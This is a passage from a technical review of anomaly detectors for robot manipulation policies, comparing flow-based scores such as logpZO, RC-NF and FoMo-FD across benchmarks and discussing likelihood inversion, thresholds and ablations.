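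The rankings also don't show how much results differ between tasks. RND is one of the two best scores on average, but it appears to miss most failures on Toolhang. The paper reports RND's weighted accuracy at several target false alarm rates, which can be used to roughly estimate how many failures it catches. If RND flagged 5% of successes, as intended, then its weighted accuracy of 84% on Transport means it caught about 82% of failures, and its 38% on Toolhang means it caught about 21%. Even with false alarms on 20% of successes, it would catch only about half of the failures on Toolhang.

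On hardware, logpZO ranked in the top three in 10 of 12 comparisons and first in five. PCA-kmeans, a much simpler method, compresses the training embeddings, groups them into 64 clusters and measures the distance from a new embedding to the nearest cluster centre. It ranked in the top three in nine comparisons and first in two. With so few failures per setting, the difference between 10 and nine top-three finishes means little.

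### lopO against logpZO

FAIL-Detect comes closest to directly testing raw likelihood on policy embeddings, because the lopO and logpZO scores are meant to differ only in the volume term. The paper plots lopO's accuracy as bars and discusses only the stronger scores in the text, but the published counts limit how well lopO can have done.

Sixteen comparisons have 48 top-three places. logpZO and RND took 12 each, a movement-smoothness score called SPARC took seven, STAC six and PCA-kmeans three. That leaves eight places, plus any created by ties, for lopO and three other learned scores combined, so lopO is very unlikely to have matched logpZO's 12. There is even less room among the first places, because logpZO, RND and STAC together took 17 in 16 comparisons, which means some were shared.

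In the hardware tests, logpZO, PCA-kmeans, RND and CFM (another flow-based score) appear to account for all 36 top-three places. If there were no ties, lopO never ranked in the top three on the real robot. Ties are likely in tests with 20 rollouts, though, so lopO may have shared one or two of those places.

lopO therefore did worse than logpZO overall, which is what likelihood inversion would produce if the volume term gave failures too high a density. It is also what a noisy divergence estimate would produce. Random errors in lopO spread out the scores of successful rollouts, which widens the conformal band, and failures then stay inside it. Inversion keeps failures inside the band too. In both cases the detector catches few failures while its false alarm rate stays near the target, so even separate bars for detection and false alarms can't tell the two apart. A flow with inaccurate derivatives,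 which flow matching permits, would be a third possible cause.

Even a bar at the level of chance would be ambiguous, because a meaningless score and an inverted one would look nearly the same on a bar chart with error bars. Failed rollouts usually last longer than successful ones, so a meaningless score has more opportunities to cross the threshold. Suppose such a score falsely flags 5% of Square successes within 151 steps, and its alarms come at a steady rate. After 352 steps it would have flagged about 11% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 53%. An inverted score would catch fewer failures, perhaps none, giving a balanced accuracy between about 48% and 50%.

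logpZO's good results are better evidence, but they concern whole rollouts. One high score at any moment is enough for a detection. Imagine that a nut slips, the score jumps for three frames, and the robot then stalls in a pose that the flow considers very ordinary. The test counts a correct detection although most of the frames after the failure scored as safer than normal. logpZO evidently isn't inverted at every moment of most failures, or it wouldn't catch them. It could still be inverted for much of a failed rollout.

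Comparing individual frames would better distinguish inversion from noise. This would mean matching frames from after the nut has slipped with frames from successful rollouts at the same stage of the task, then calculating the AUROC separately for lopO, the noise-space score and the volume term. A volume term that consistently favours the failed frames would point to inversion, while one that scatters around the same average for both groups would point to noise. Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's likelihood this way for images of house numbers, and there are enough simulated rollouts to do the same for robots.

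### Gripper readings and changed scenes

Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes follow simple robot readings, such as whether the gripper is open or closed, more than the images. This could explain their most persuasive examples of the detector recognising a failure, in which the logpZO score jumps when the nut slips from the gripper and when both arms drop the hammer. A gripper that loses its object often closes further than it did in any demonstration, and the jump might come from that reading alone.

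If the detector relies mainly on joint and gripper readings, it would still be useful for dropped objects, but it would probably miss failures that only the camera can detect, such as a half-wiped spill. Fitting the same flow to joint and gripper readings alone would be an easy way to check this. If the accuracy hardly changed, the results would provide little evidence about density estimation on image features, which make up most of the embedding.

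The other weakness is that the threshold transferred poorly to changed scenes on the real robot. In simulation, a band calibrated in normal conditions still worked after the camera shift. On the real robot, most scores did worse with such a band once the scene had changed, and in some settings the detector flagged every rollout, including the successes. Recalibrating with successes from the changed scene helped, but that requires collecting successful rollouts for every new towel or table layout.

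Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures. That may be true of some, but it is unlikely to be true of all. The simpler explanation is that the new towel or distractor changes the embedding in every frame, whether or not the robot succeeds. A detector that flags every attempt with a green towel can't show which attempts need help.

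This error is mildly reassuring about inversion. The scores that flagged everything rated the unfamiliar scenes as more anomalous than the familiar ones, whereas an inverted score would have rated them as safer and raised no alarm. But this applies to changes of scene, and a failure among familiar objects may move the embedding quite differently.

### FIPER: a flow fitted to a few rollouts

Two papers at NeurIPS 2025 used logpZO as a baseline, and both changed how it was trained. In the first, Römer and colleagues compared it with their detector, FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the embedding looks unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are also uncertain. They trained logpZO's flow on the same policy rollouts as FIPER instead of on human demonstrations. They also describe solving the flow's differential equation to get the noise vector, so their logpZO should be the full noise-space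 score rather than the one-step version.

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. "RND" is FIPER's embedding score used alone, and "Actions" is its action-uncertainty score used alone.

| Task | Embedding size | Training rollouts | logpZO | RND | Actions | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 128 | 50 | 67 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Stacking blocks | 128 | 50 | 69 | 70 | 73 | 73 |
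| Pushing a T shape | 64 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 71 | 71 |
| Folding a rope | 512 | 10 | 65 | 72 | 82 | 85 |
| Pushing a chair | 96 | 10 | 92 | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Average | | | 69 | 67 | 74 | 78 |

logpZO was the best of the four baselines on average and had the highest accuracy of any method on sorting. It was slower there, however, with alarms coming after 48% of the maximum rollout length, compared with 32% for FIPER.

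The chair result is surprising given how little data the flow was trained on. Rollouts in that task last about eight policy steps on average, so ten rollouts give around 80 embeddings of 96 numbers each, too few for any model to learn a detailed density. The flow presumably learned roughly where the normal embeddings lie, and that was enough because the failures involve the chair turning far out of position. The test set is also small, with 20 rollouts and about seven failures, so one more missed failure would lower the score by about seven points.

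On the T-shape task, both embedding scores were close to chance, while the action scores reached 71%. A better density model would probably not have helped much, because the embedding may not distinguish a failure in which the T rests partly over the target at the wrong angle from a T on its way to the right position. RND raised its alarms after only 2% of the maximum length, which suggests that it flagged almost everything, including successes, the opposite of what an inverted score would do.

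Römer and colleagues also found that judging each time step separately, as FAIL-Detect does, flags most successful rollouts. Adding up the scores over a short sliding window removed many of these false alarms, since a single strange frame no longer sets off an alarm, and delayed detection only slightly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FAIL-Detect because it replaced the method's conformal band with a separate quantile at every time step. The window's advantage might be smaller with the band.

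The main results are more favorable to logpZO because Römer and colleagues chose, for every method, the window length and threshold type that gave the best combination of accuracy and early warning across all the tasks. A user who had to fix the window in advance could expect somewhat less than 69%.

### SAFE: a flow for successes and a flow for failures

The second paper, *SAFE* (2025), moves from policies trained for one task to vision-language-action models, large policies that follow written instructions across many tasks. Its detector, also called SAFE, is a small network trained on labelled successes and failures. SAFE and logpZO both received the policy's internal features from the last layer before the action output.

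To let logpZO use the labelled failures as well, the researchers trained one model on successful rollouts and another on failed ones. The anomaly score is the first model's score minus the second's. With exact log-likelihoods, this would be a very good idea, since

$$-\log p_{\text{success}}(x) + \log p_{\text{failure}}(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{failure}}(x)}{p_{\text{success}}(x)},$$

which ranks embeddings in the same order as the Neyman–Pearson ratio and so can't be beaten. But the two flows learn from different data, so the volume terms that logpZO omits don't cancel, and the difference no longer has this meaning. lopO would have been the natural choice here, if its divergence could be computed accurately enough, but *SAFE* doesn't test it.

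The table gives AUROC in percent, first for tasks in the training data, then for new tasks. The nearest-neighbour score uses the same features and subtracts the distance to failures from the distance to successes. LIBERO and SimplerEnv are simulated benchmarks, and OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST are policies. The SimplerEnv tests use a reproduction of π0.

| Policy and benchmark | logpZO | Nearest neighbours | SAFE |
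|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 61.6 / 52.9 | 66.0 / 55.2 | 72.7 / 73.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 91.5 / 83.1 | 92.0 / 84.1 | 90.1 / 80.4 |
| π0, LIBERO | 76.8 / 73.2 | 75.6 / 70.7 | 73.5 / 73.3 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 88.8 / 74.7 | 89.7 / 68.4 | 89.5 / 84.8 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 64.4 / 52.2 | 80.4 / 60.3 | 86.8 / 64.2 |

In simulation, logpZO did about as well as nearest neighbours, averaging 79.7% on familiar tasks and 71.0% on new ones. On the real robot, it scored 16 points lower than nearest neighbours on familiar tasks. The features evidently contained the information, because a simple distance search found it, so the problem must have been in the flow or the score.

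*SAFE* attributes logpZO's weakness to overfitting on the training tasks, but that doesn't explain the real-robot result, which was already poor on those tasks. logpZO also lost fewer points on new tasks (12) than nearest neighbours (20) or SAFE itself (23). Some of the differences in simulation are within the noise. The result on unseen SimplerEnv tasks has a standard deviation of 15 points across three random task splits.

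How well a detector works seems to depend heavily on how the policy fails. When π0-FAST failed in LIBERO, its actions typically became unstable and the arm moved into strange positions, sometimes out of the camera's view. These states are far from any successful one, and every method that measured distance or density in the features did well except PCA-kmeans. OpenVLA more often froze or trembled in one place midway through the task. A frozen arm may look like an ordinary moment of a successful rollout and be abnormal only because it stays there. logpZO was barely above chance for OpenVLA on new tasks.

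A score that accumulates over time might have caught more of these freezes. The researchers summed the distance-based methods' scores over the rollout if that improved results on familiar tasks, but they ran logpZO and RND in their original form, one step at a time. The version of SAFE that did better on new tasks also accumulates its output. The test therefore probably understates how well the flow could detect failures if its scores were accumulated too.

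The evaluation controls for rollout length more strictly than many robotics papers do. LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as it succeeds, while failures run to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. The researchers therefore cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing the AUROC. None of the ten logpZO results is below 50%, but this isn't much evidence against inversion, because the second flow was trained on data that included failures and could have compensated for a first flow that rated them as too normal.

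Thresholds transferred poorly here as well. The conformal bands were calibrated on familiar tasks, and a new task breaks the exchangeability they assume, as a new towel does. On new tasks, no baseline kept its false alarm rate near the target across all five benchmarks, and SAFE's rate exceeded the target on three.

### Later comparisons

logpZO has also been used as a baseline in tests of FoMo-FD and of RC-NF, a detector that fits a flow to object motion. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results from papers, lists more re-tests of Xu and colleagues' detector. Its balanced accuracy is 78.6% on familiar LIBERO tasks and 68.1% on new ones. It also does better on familiar tasks than on new ones in a kitchen environment (89.5% and 83.7%) and in one with cubes (69.9% and 66%). On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, the order is reversed, with 61.8% on familiar tasks and 67.4% on new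 ones, which simple overfitting wouldn't explain.

On the same LIBERO tasks, the site lists FIPER, the detector from Römer and colleagues, at 67.2% and 60.9%. Both figures are below FAIL-Detect's, although FIPER beat FAIL-Detect by nine points in its own paper. The listings don't include the features, training data or thresholds behind each number, so the reversal may have little to do with the detectors' scoring methods. FIPER's paper tested small single-task policies, and its action-uncertainty score may work less well on a large multitask policy.

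logpZO's best result in these listings comes from a simulated pick-and-place task. Wizwand's *Failure / predicate detection on MW Pick-Place* (2026) gives it an F1 score of 99.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. A rival called ETL reached 96.1% with a threshold chosen to maximise F1 and 92.3% with a conformal one. The choice of threshold alone moved ETL's result by almost four points, more than the three points between its better version and logpZO.

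## RC-NF: a flow on object motion, conditioned on task and robot state

*RC-NF* (robot-conditioned normalizing flow; Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fits a flow to the movement of the objects that the robot handles and uses the full log-likelihood as the score. FAIL-Detect instead fits its flow to the policy embedding, and its preferred score drops the volume term. RC-NF doesn't use the policy's internal features, so in principle it can run beside any policy. The real-robot trials run it beside π0.

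### From video to moving points

SAM2, a pretrained model that tracks objects through a video, outlines each object, starting from a box around it in the first frame. In simulation, the researchers compute this box from the simulator's geometry. On the real robot, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro draws it from the instruction and the camera image. Software then places a grid of sample points inside each outline and records their image coordinates. The flow receives these coordinates for a window of 12 time steps, without colour, texture or background.

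The approach borrows from video surveillance. *Normalizing Flows for Human Pose Anomaly Detection* (Hirschorn and Avidan, 2022) fitted a Glow-style flow with only about 1,000 parameters to the joint positions of pedestrians, and reached an AUROC of 85.9% on ShanghaiTech, a standard surveillance benchmark. Hirschorn and Avidan argue that body positions carry meaning that pixels lack, so the flow has to learn about behaviour. This seems only partly right, because an object is usually in almost the same place from one frame to the next, and a flow can therefore predict its coordinates from neighbouring frames much as an image flow predicts pixels from neighbouring pixels.

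### The density of a movement

RC-NF has 12 flow steps, each with a coupling layer that splits the window in time. The layer copies the earlier half $x_b$ and changes the later half $x_t$:

$$y_t = \gamma \odot x_t + \beta, \qquad (\gamma, \beta) = \mathrm{RCPQNet}(x_b, s, \tau).$$

RCPQNet is a neural network that also receives the robot state $s$ (joint readings, gripper and hand pose) and a vector $\tau$ that identifies the task. In effect, the layer uses the objects' earlier positions, the robot state and the task to predict where the objects should be.

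The network processes the points in two branches. The shape branch centres and rescales the whole cloud of points in each frame, which preserves the objects' positions relative to one another. The position branch restores the location information that this step removes. An attention mechanism then uses the robot state, adjusted for the task, to select the relevant features from both branches.

If $z$ is the resulting noise vector and $y_i$ the output of step $i$, the anomaly score is

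$$-\log p(x \mid s, \tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z - \mu_\tau\|^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{12} \log\left|\det\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial y_{i-1}}\right| + \text{constant}.$$

RC-NF models a conditional density, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a check on the joint distribution of objects and robot states. The joint log-density would include another term, $\log p(s \mid \tau)$, for how usual the robot state is. Without that term, a strange arm posture affects the score only if the objects' movement doesn't fit the posture or if the unfamiliar input disturbs the network's predictions.

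### A separate centre for each task

The centre $\mu_\tau$ of the Gaussian depends on the task. RC-NF uses ten vectors of length 5, one per task, spread evenly over a sphere in 12 dimensions, and repeats each vector's 12 entries for every point and both coordinates. The vectors are 7.45 apart, so a flow that mapped a movement to the wrong task's centre would add about 56 nats to the score for every sampled point.

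The separate centres may not be needed. Subtracting $\mu_\tau$ from the flow's output gives a flow centred at zero with the same volume term and the same densities. The coupling layers already receive $\tau$, so they could learn this shift themselves. At test time, the network and the Gaussian both use the current task's vector, and the density doesn't depend on the other centres. Separate centres can help only indirectly, if training makes the layers recognise a task from the movement itself.

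Hirschorn and Avidan's supervised version uses one centre for normal behaviour and a distant one for known abnormal behaviour. The flow doesn't receive the label, so it has to learn to tell from the movement which centre each example belongs to.

### A constant threshold

RC-NF uses one constant threshold per task, equal to the mean score on one set of successful demonstrations plus a high quantile of the deviations from that mean in a second set. On the real robot, the target false alarm rate is 5%. That rate may not hold for the policy's own successful rollouts, because the calibration data are human demonstrations.

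A constant threshold also requires normal scores to stay level during the task. Demonstrations contain many similar approach movements and fewer, more varied movements around the grasp, so a flow fitted to them directly would probably score normal grasps as anomalous. Partway through training, Zhou and colleagues use the model's results to resample the data, with fewer redundant frames and more under-represented ones. The flow then estimates the density of the resampled data rather than the original demonstrations. This is sensible, since a normal grasp shouldn't set off an alarm just because grasps take up little of the recording.

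### The LIBERO-Anomaly-10 test

The researchers built their benchmark, LIBERO-Anomaly-10, from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks that *SAFE* calls the most challenging in LIBERO. RC-NF trains on 50 normal demonstrations per task. The test introduces three kinds of fault:

- **Gripper open:** the gripper stays open when it should grasp, and the object remains untouched.
- **Slippage:** the simulator sets the gripper's friction to zero while it holds an object.
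- **Wrong compartment:** the robot moves a book towards the left, front or right compartment of a desk caddy instead of the back one.

Gripper faults occur in all ten tasks, but the wrong-compartment fault occurs only in the book task. The table gives AUROC and average precision in percent. Average precision is the share of flagged frames that are abnormal, averaged over all detection rates.

| Detector | Gripper open | Slippage | Wrong compartment | Average |
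|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 93.1 / 97.8 | 92.0 / 91.8 | 96.8 / 95.9 | 93.1 / 94.9 |
| GPT-5 | 91.4 / 96.4 | 89.4 / 87.2 | 49.0 / 40.2 | 85.0 / 85.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 87.5 / 94.0 | 85.5 / 82.9 | 52.9 / 42.9 | 82.1 / 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 / 93.3 | 86.3 / 85.1 | 51.7 / 42.7 | 81.9 / 83.1 |
| FAIL-Detect | 78.8 / 90.3 | 66.7 / 69.3 | 65.6 / 58.2 | 71.8 / 77.0 |

A random score's average precision equals the share of abnormal frames, so the average precision figures aren't comparable between faults. The averages match weighting each fault by its number of task variants (10, 10 and 3). About three quarters of RC-NF's average AUROC lead over GPT-5 comes from the three misplacements of a single book. On the gripper faults, the lead is only two to three points. All three language models date from 2025, so the test doesn't show how current ones would perform.

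The labels mark every frame before the fault as normal and every frame after it as abnormal, so within a single rollout, a detector that output only the elapsed time would score 100%. Its advantage would shrink once rollouts with different fault times were pooled, but the paper doesn't include this baseline. RC-NF doesn't take time as an input, though the robot state roughly indicates how far the task has progressed. FAIL-Detect's input also includes the robot state, so this can't easily explain the performance gap between the two methods.

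### Was FAIL-Detect a fair baseline?

Zhou and colleagues used the parameters from FAIL-Detect's published code, but the test puts FAIL-Detect at a disadvantage. Its input covers two time steps, while RC-NF's covers 12, which should help RC-NF detect a slipping object. The AUROC also ignores FAIL-Detect's time-varying threshold. If FAIL-Detect's scores for normal behavior rise and fall during a task, pooling frames from every stage lowers its AUROC. RC-NF should be less affected because it is trained to keep its scores level.

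FAIL-Detect also receives no task label. In a further experiment, the researchers added the three wrong placements to the training data as separate tasks. RC-NF's results hardly changed, but FAIL-Detect's fell to about 50%. This is expected because a book moving left was now normal for one of the training tasks. FAIL-Detect had no input showing which task the robot had been given, so a better density model could hardly have helped. Fitting one detector per task, as Xu and colleagues did, would remove this problem.

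Results in other papers suggest that the baseline's 71.8% isn't unusually low. *SentryVLA* (2026) tested FAIL-Detect on ordinary failures of π0, with one score per rollout. On LIBERO-10, the AUROC was 64.0% for tasks in the detector's training data and 47.3% for new ones. On LIBERO-Object, a set of simpler object-handling tasks, the corresponding figures were 94.6% and 90.4%. In *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026), logpZO reached 77.7% on LIBERO and 80.9% on the related benchmark LIBERO-PRO.

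*SentryVLA*'s own state score is a Mahalanobis distance on π0's internal features. On LIBERO-10, it scored 64.1% on familiar tasks, no better than FAIL-Detect, and 70.9% on new ones. Policy features can therefore support better detection than FAIL-Detect achieved there on new tasks, but both results are well below what RC-NF achieved on its own benchmark.

### What the ablations separate

RC-NF differs from FAIL-Detect in its input, conditioning, time window and architecture, so its lead doesn't show which change matters. The ablations, which remove one component at a time, give a partial answer. The table gives AUROC in percent.

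| Version | Gripper open | Slippage | Wrong compartment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RC-NF | 93.1 | 92.0 | 96.8 | 93.1 |
| No task vector | 87.7 | 86.7 | 81.4 | 86.4 |
| No robot state | 63.3 | 74.4 | 89.3 | 71.5 |
| No position branch | 90.5 | 89.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| No shape branch | 76.7 | 77.6 | 10.2 | 68.4 |

Without the robot state, RC-NF averages 71.5%, almost the same as FAIL-Detect, so replacing image features with clean object outlines does not by itself explain the gain. The drop is largest when the gripper stays open, because an object resting on a table looks normal unless the arm is lifting and the object should be rising with it.

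By the same reasoning, RC-NF might miss a failure in which the arm freezes. If the objects also stay still, their positions are easy to predict and fit the robot's lack of movement, so RC-NF could assign them a high density. In *SAFE*'s real-robot tests, π0-FAST froze in at least one failed rollout, but LIBERO-Anomaly-10 doesn't include such failures.

Removing the task vector lowers performance by 15 points on the wrong-compartment case and by about five on each gripper fault. This supports giving the detector the task, but it doesn't show that the separate centres help, because the ablation also removed the task information from the network. When the three wrong placements were also in the training data, the version without a task vector fell to around 60%.

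RC-NF doesn't apply its conditioning to a flow on policy embeddings or test a shorter time window. It also doesn't compare the full likelihood with the noise-space score from the same flow, so we can't tell from the results whether keeping the volume term helped or hurt.

### An AUROC of 10%

The version without the shape branch had an AUROC of 10.2% on the wrong-compartment fault. In about nine out of ten pairs, it gave the frame from after the fault a higher density than the frame from before it. This looks like likelihood inversion. The pattern is far too consistent to be noise alone, although it involves only one task.

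A more ordinary possibility is that the last part of the book task has a higher density than the beginning, even in successful rollouts. Since abnormal frames always come later, this would also push the AUROC below 50%. Comparing the misplaced book with a correctly placed one at the same stage would distinguish the two explanations.

Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026), in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, expect such errors when a detector uses the likelihood of observed time series because, in their view, this likelihood measures how common a configuration is, not whether it follows the expected dynamics. They move the anomaly test to the noise space of a conditional flow. The full RC-NF reaches 96.8% with a likelihood that includes the volume term, so such a likelihood can still rank this fault correctly. But removing one branch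 of the network changed the result by 87 points, which suggests that the ranking depends heavily on how the network represents the objects.

### Speed and real-robot trials

RC-NF takes 86.7 milliseconds to process each frame on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. SAM2 accounts for 50 milliseconds of this and the flow for 30. The delay between a fault and its alarm also depends on how many frames of abnormal movement it takes to push the score over the threshold. The paper doesn't report an average for this delay.

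In the real-robot trials, a Franka arm controlled by π0 had to put a blue ball into an open drawer. When the drawer closed midway, π0 alone carried on and failed. With RC-NF, the score rose sharply and the robot paused, so that a person or a language-model planner could revise the plan and have the robot open the drawer first. In another trial, the researchers took the ball from the gripper and put it back on the table, and it later rolled behind the gripper. Each time, an alarm made the arm move back towards its starting position until the score was normal again, and π0 then resumed. Zhou and colleagues describe these trials as examples, without success rates or false alarm counts, so the trials show that the detector can trigger a recovery but not how reliably.

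### Dependence on the segmenter

Apart from the robot state, only the objects SAM2 tracks can affect the score. A hand reaching into the scene or a liquid spreading across the table would go unnoticed unless it disturbed the arm or a tracked object. The outlines come from a single camera and contain no depth, so movement towards or away from the camera changes them little. If the gripper hides an object, or SAM2 switches to a similar object nearby, the points can move abnormally during a success or normally during a failure. The benchmark probably understates this problem because the simulator supplied the first box for every object.

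RC-NF also can't monitor π0 on a new instruction without more training. Each task vector belongs to one of the training tasks, so a new task needs its own vector and demonstrations. FAIL-Detect also needs new demonstrations, but it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which objects matter.

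## FoMo-FD: scoring the next embedding given the past

RC-NF needs a segmenter to track each object, which is hard to arrange in surgery. FoMo-FD also scores movement with a conditional flow, but it uses the robot's commanded actions and features of the whole camera image. Huang and colleagues submitted the work in July 2026, and a robotics journal accepted it in November.

### Predicting four steps ahead

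DINOv2 divides each camera image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and computes 768 features per patch, or about 197,000 numbers per image. An autoencoder trained on the demonstrations compresses these to eight numbers per patch, or 2,048 per image. The compressed vector isn't the policy embedding, but the policy uses the same frozen DINOv2 network, so the policy and detector start from the same features.

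FoMo-FD adapts a video forecaster by Boduljak, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *VFMF*, which generates the features of the next frame by flow matching and repeats this to look further ahead. FoMo-FD instead jumps directly to the fourth step. If $z_t$ is the compressed vector at time $t$ and $a_t$ the commanded action, the model learns the distribution

$$p(z_t \mid c_t), \qquad c_t = (z_{t-7}, z_{t-6}, z_{t-5}, z_{t-4};\ a_{t-4}, a_{t-3}, a_{t-2}, a_{t-1}).$$

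At test time, the flow maps the observed embedding $z_t$ back to a noise vector, conditioned on the context $c_t$. The squared length of that vector is the anomaly score. This is the same kind of score as logpZO, except that the mapping depends on the past four embeddings and the commands. Each camera has its own model branch, score and threshold.

In an earlier version of the paper, lengthening the gap from one step to four raised the share of failures the wrist-camera detector caught from 42.2% to 96.6%. A slipping object falls only slightly behind the gripper in one step, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, but the lag grows over four steps (0.4 seconds on the real robot). Four was the longest gap tested. The earlier version justified the choice with these results, which came from the same failures as the headline figure, so that figure may be slightly too high. The revised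 version gives a different reason, that the policy also plans four actions at a time.

### Marginal and conditional density

FAIL-Detect estimates a marginal density, $p(z)$, which describes how common an embedding is across all moments of all demonstrations. FoMo-FD estimates a conditional density, $p(z \mid c)$, which describes how likely the embedding is given what came just before. Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, write the relation between the two as

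$$p(z) = \int p(z \mid c)\,p(c)\,dc.$$

The integral averages over every context in which $z$ could occur, so an embedding that is very unlikely in the current context can still have a high marginal density if it is common in another. The paper's example is a fast heart rate, which is normal during exercise but alarming at rest. A larger or better-trained model of $p(z)$ doesn't help, because $p(z)$ doesn't include the current context.

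Suppose a gripper is holding a ring, and one number in the embedding follows the ring's position, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the whole task. Given the last few frames and the commands, the number should now be 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ring slips, and the number stays at 0.1. That value is ordinary under the marginal density, where it is slightly more probable than 0.4, but it is six standard deviations from the conditional mean, which adds 36 to an accurately computed score.

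That alone would not set off an alarm, because the scores of normal images have a standard deviation of about 64 when an embedding has 2,048 numbers. But if the ring covers two patches and all 16 of their numbers shift this far, the score rises by 576, or nine standard deviations. The marginal score would hardly change. In another rollout, the ring might stop farther from the average position than it should, making the marginal density slightly lower than expected. Over many slips, the marginal score is uninformative about the ring and doesn't consistently make slips look safer.

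The volume term would be especially troublesome in a conditional model because some moments are harder to predict than others. If the embedding's conditional standard deviation is twice as large in every direction during a normal grasp as in free motion, its average log-density is lower by $2048 \times \log 2$, about 1,420 nats. Ordinary variation among normal embeddings is about 32 nats. A constant threshold on the conditional likelihood would therefore flag every grasp or miss most failures elsewhere. The noise-space score avoids this problem if the transport is accurate, since normal embeddings become standard Gaussian noise in every context.

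*Flow-CAD* (2026) applies conditional flow matching to tabular data, with the same aim of finding values that are unusual in context though common overall. It also avoids computing a likelihood, and scores each observation by the residuals of the learned flow.

### Four surgical tasks

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD with the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a widely used surgical robot. The simulated tasks were picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and the tasks on real hardware were pulling back a piece of tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube). One operator recorded 250 demonstrations for each simulated task and 100 for each real one.

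The 20 failure modes include bad grasps, misplaced objects, disturbances such as a foreign needle entering the scene, and faults in the camera or the arm. There were 320 failed rollouts, 240 of them in simulation, and 80 successful ones. The researchers used another 19 successful rollouts per task to set the thresholds. The policy produced 90 of the failures by itself, and the researchers induced the other 230, for example by forcing the gripper open or changing how far the arm moved for a given command. Inducing faults allows many failure types to be tested, but induced faults may be more abrupt than those a policy produces by itself.

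The table gives the percentage of failed rollouts detected. The logpZO baseline is a flow fitted to the policy's visual tokens, the image features the policy receives.

| Detector | Wrist camera | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | 95.6 | 46.2 |
| logpZO | 61.9 | 47.2 |
| FoMo-FD combined with logpZO | 97.2 | 64.1 |
| FoMo-FD without action input | 83.4 | – |

On the wrist camera, FoMo-FD detected 306 of the 320 failures and raised two false alarms in 80 successes, a rate of 2.5%. With so few successes, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. The main model also did somewhat better than a typical training run. Across four runs with different random seeds, the detection rate averaged 93.4% and the false alarm rate averaged 4.7%, close to the 5% that the threshold allows. The advantage over logpZO is so large that neither the small sample nor the better-than-typical run matters much.

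Alarms for detected wrist-camera failures came an average of 0.98 seconds after onset. That is fast enough to stop many slow movements, but probably too late to prevent a drop.

The choice of features also affected the baseline, logpZO. In the earlier version of the paper, logpZO received the compressed vectors that FoMo-FD uses and caught at most 52.2% of failures on the wrist camera. With the policy's visual tokens, it caught 61.9%. The compressed vectors may have lost detail that a marginal density needs, and a comparison on those features alone would have understated logpZO's performance.

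### Failures made of ordinary frames

The results for individual failure modes provide a rough test for likelihood inversion. In one mode, the researchers covered both camera views with simulated blood droplets and blurred the pictures. Image flows tend to give smooth pictures a high density, so if the policy's visual features behaved like pixels, a flow would be more likely to rate these failures as safe than any others. logpZO caught all of them. DINOv2 features had also been poor at revealing corrupted pictures in Bhuyan's tests, but the damage here was evidently severe enough to show up in them.

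This is good evidence that the noise-space score isn't inverted for a badly obscured view. It doesn't show that the full likelihood would have ranked those views correctly, because logpZO leaves out the volume term, and Huang and colleagues didn't test lopO.

logpZO did very badly on two other faults. It caught at most one of ten rollouts in which the camera froze, and none of the 20 in the ring task in which the gripper drifted sideways during the grasp. These look at first like cases of inversion, but there is a simpler explanation.

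A frozen camera keeps sending a picture it took while the task was going normally. The picture has the same features as a normal frame, so it gets the same score. No detector that examines one frame at a time can separate the two, whether it uses a perfect density model or a nearest-neighbour search. Unlike inversion, which is a wrong ranking of two different inputs, this failure involves identical inputs, and only the passage of time makes one of them abnormal.

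Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, call this a collective anomaly. Every point in a sequence can be normal under the marginal density while the whole sequence is very improbable under the joint density. A drifting grasp is plausibly a collective anomaly too. The gripper passes through positions that also occur in successful attempts, but it moves there when commanded to go somewhere else.

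However, the drift result doesn't rule out inversion. An uninformative score with a 5% false alarm rate would have about a 36% chance of missing all 20 drifts, and an inverted score would nearly always miss them all. As with FAIL-Detect, only a comparison of individual frames from the same stage of the task could distinguish an uninformative score from an inverted one.

### What the commands add

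Removing the action input lowered FoMo-FD's wrist-camera detection rate from 95.6% to 83.4%, so it missed 39 more failures. The frozen-camera rollouts show why, since FoMo-FD detected nine or ten of the ten with the actions but two without them.

When the picture first freezes, the recent frames still show movement, so even a model without actions can predict that the next frame will differ. But the detector looks back only seven frames. The real robot records ten frames per second, so after 0.7 seconds all four past embeddings come from the frozen picture. A model given only those embeddings will predict that the scene stays still, and the frozen frame will match that prediction. If the flow is accurate, the frame's noise vector would be short, which counts as very safe. If the model is also given the robot's actions, the stillness remains suspicious for as long as the arm is commanded to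 move.

The network uses the actions in two ways. Attention layers can look up individual actions, and a summary of the whole action sequence rescales the network's internal features. In the earlier version of the paper, wrist-camera detection rose from 87.2% to 88.8% with attention alone, to 90.6% with rescaling alone, and to 96.6% with both. Fixed-camera detection was less sensitive to the choice, probably because the tool and the object occupy only a small part of the image.

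Wilkinghoff and colleagues argue that detectors in general should separate the signals they score from those that only provide context, of which the command is a clear example. Their paper contains no experiments, and they concede that some anomalies break rules that hold in every context, so a simpler marginal model may be good enough. A view covered in blood is one such anomaly, and logpZO detected it without using history.

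### When the past is already abnormal

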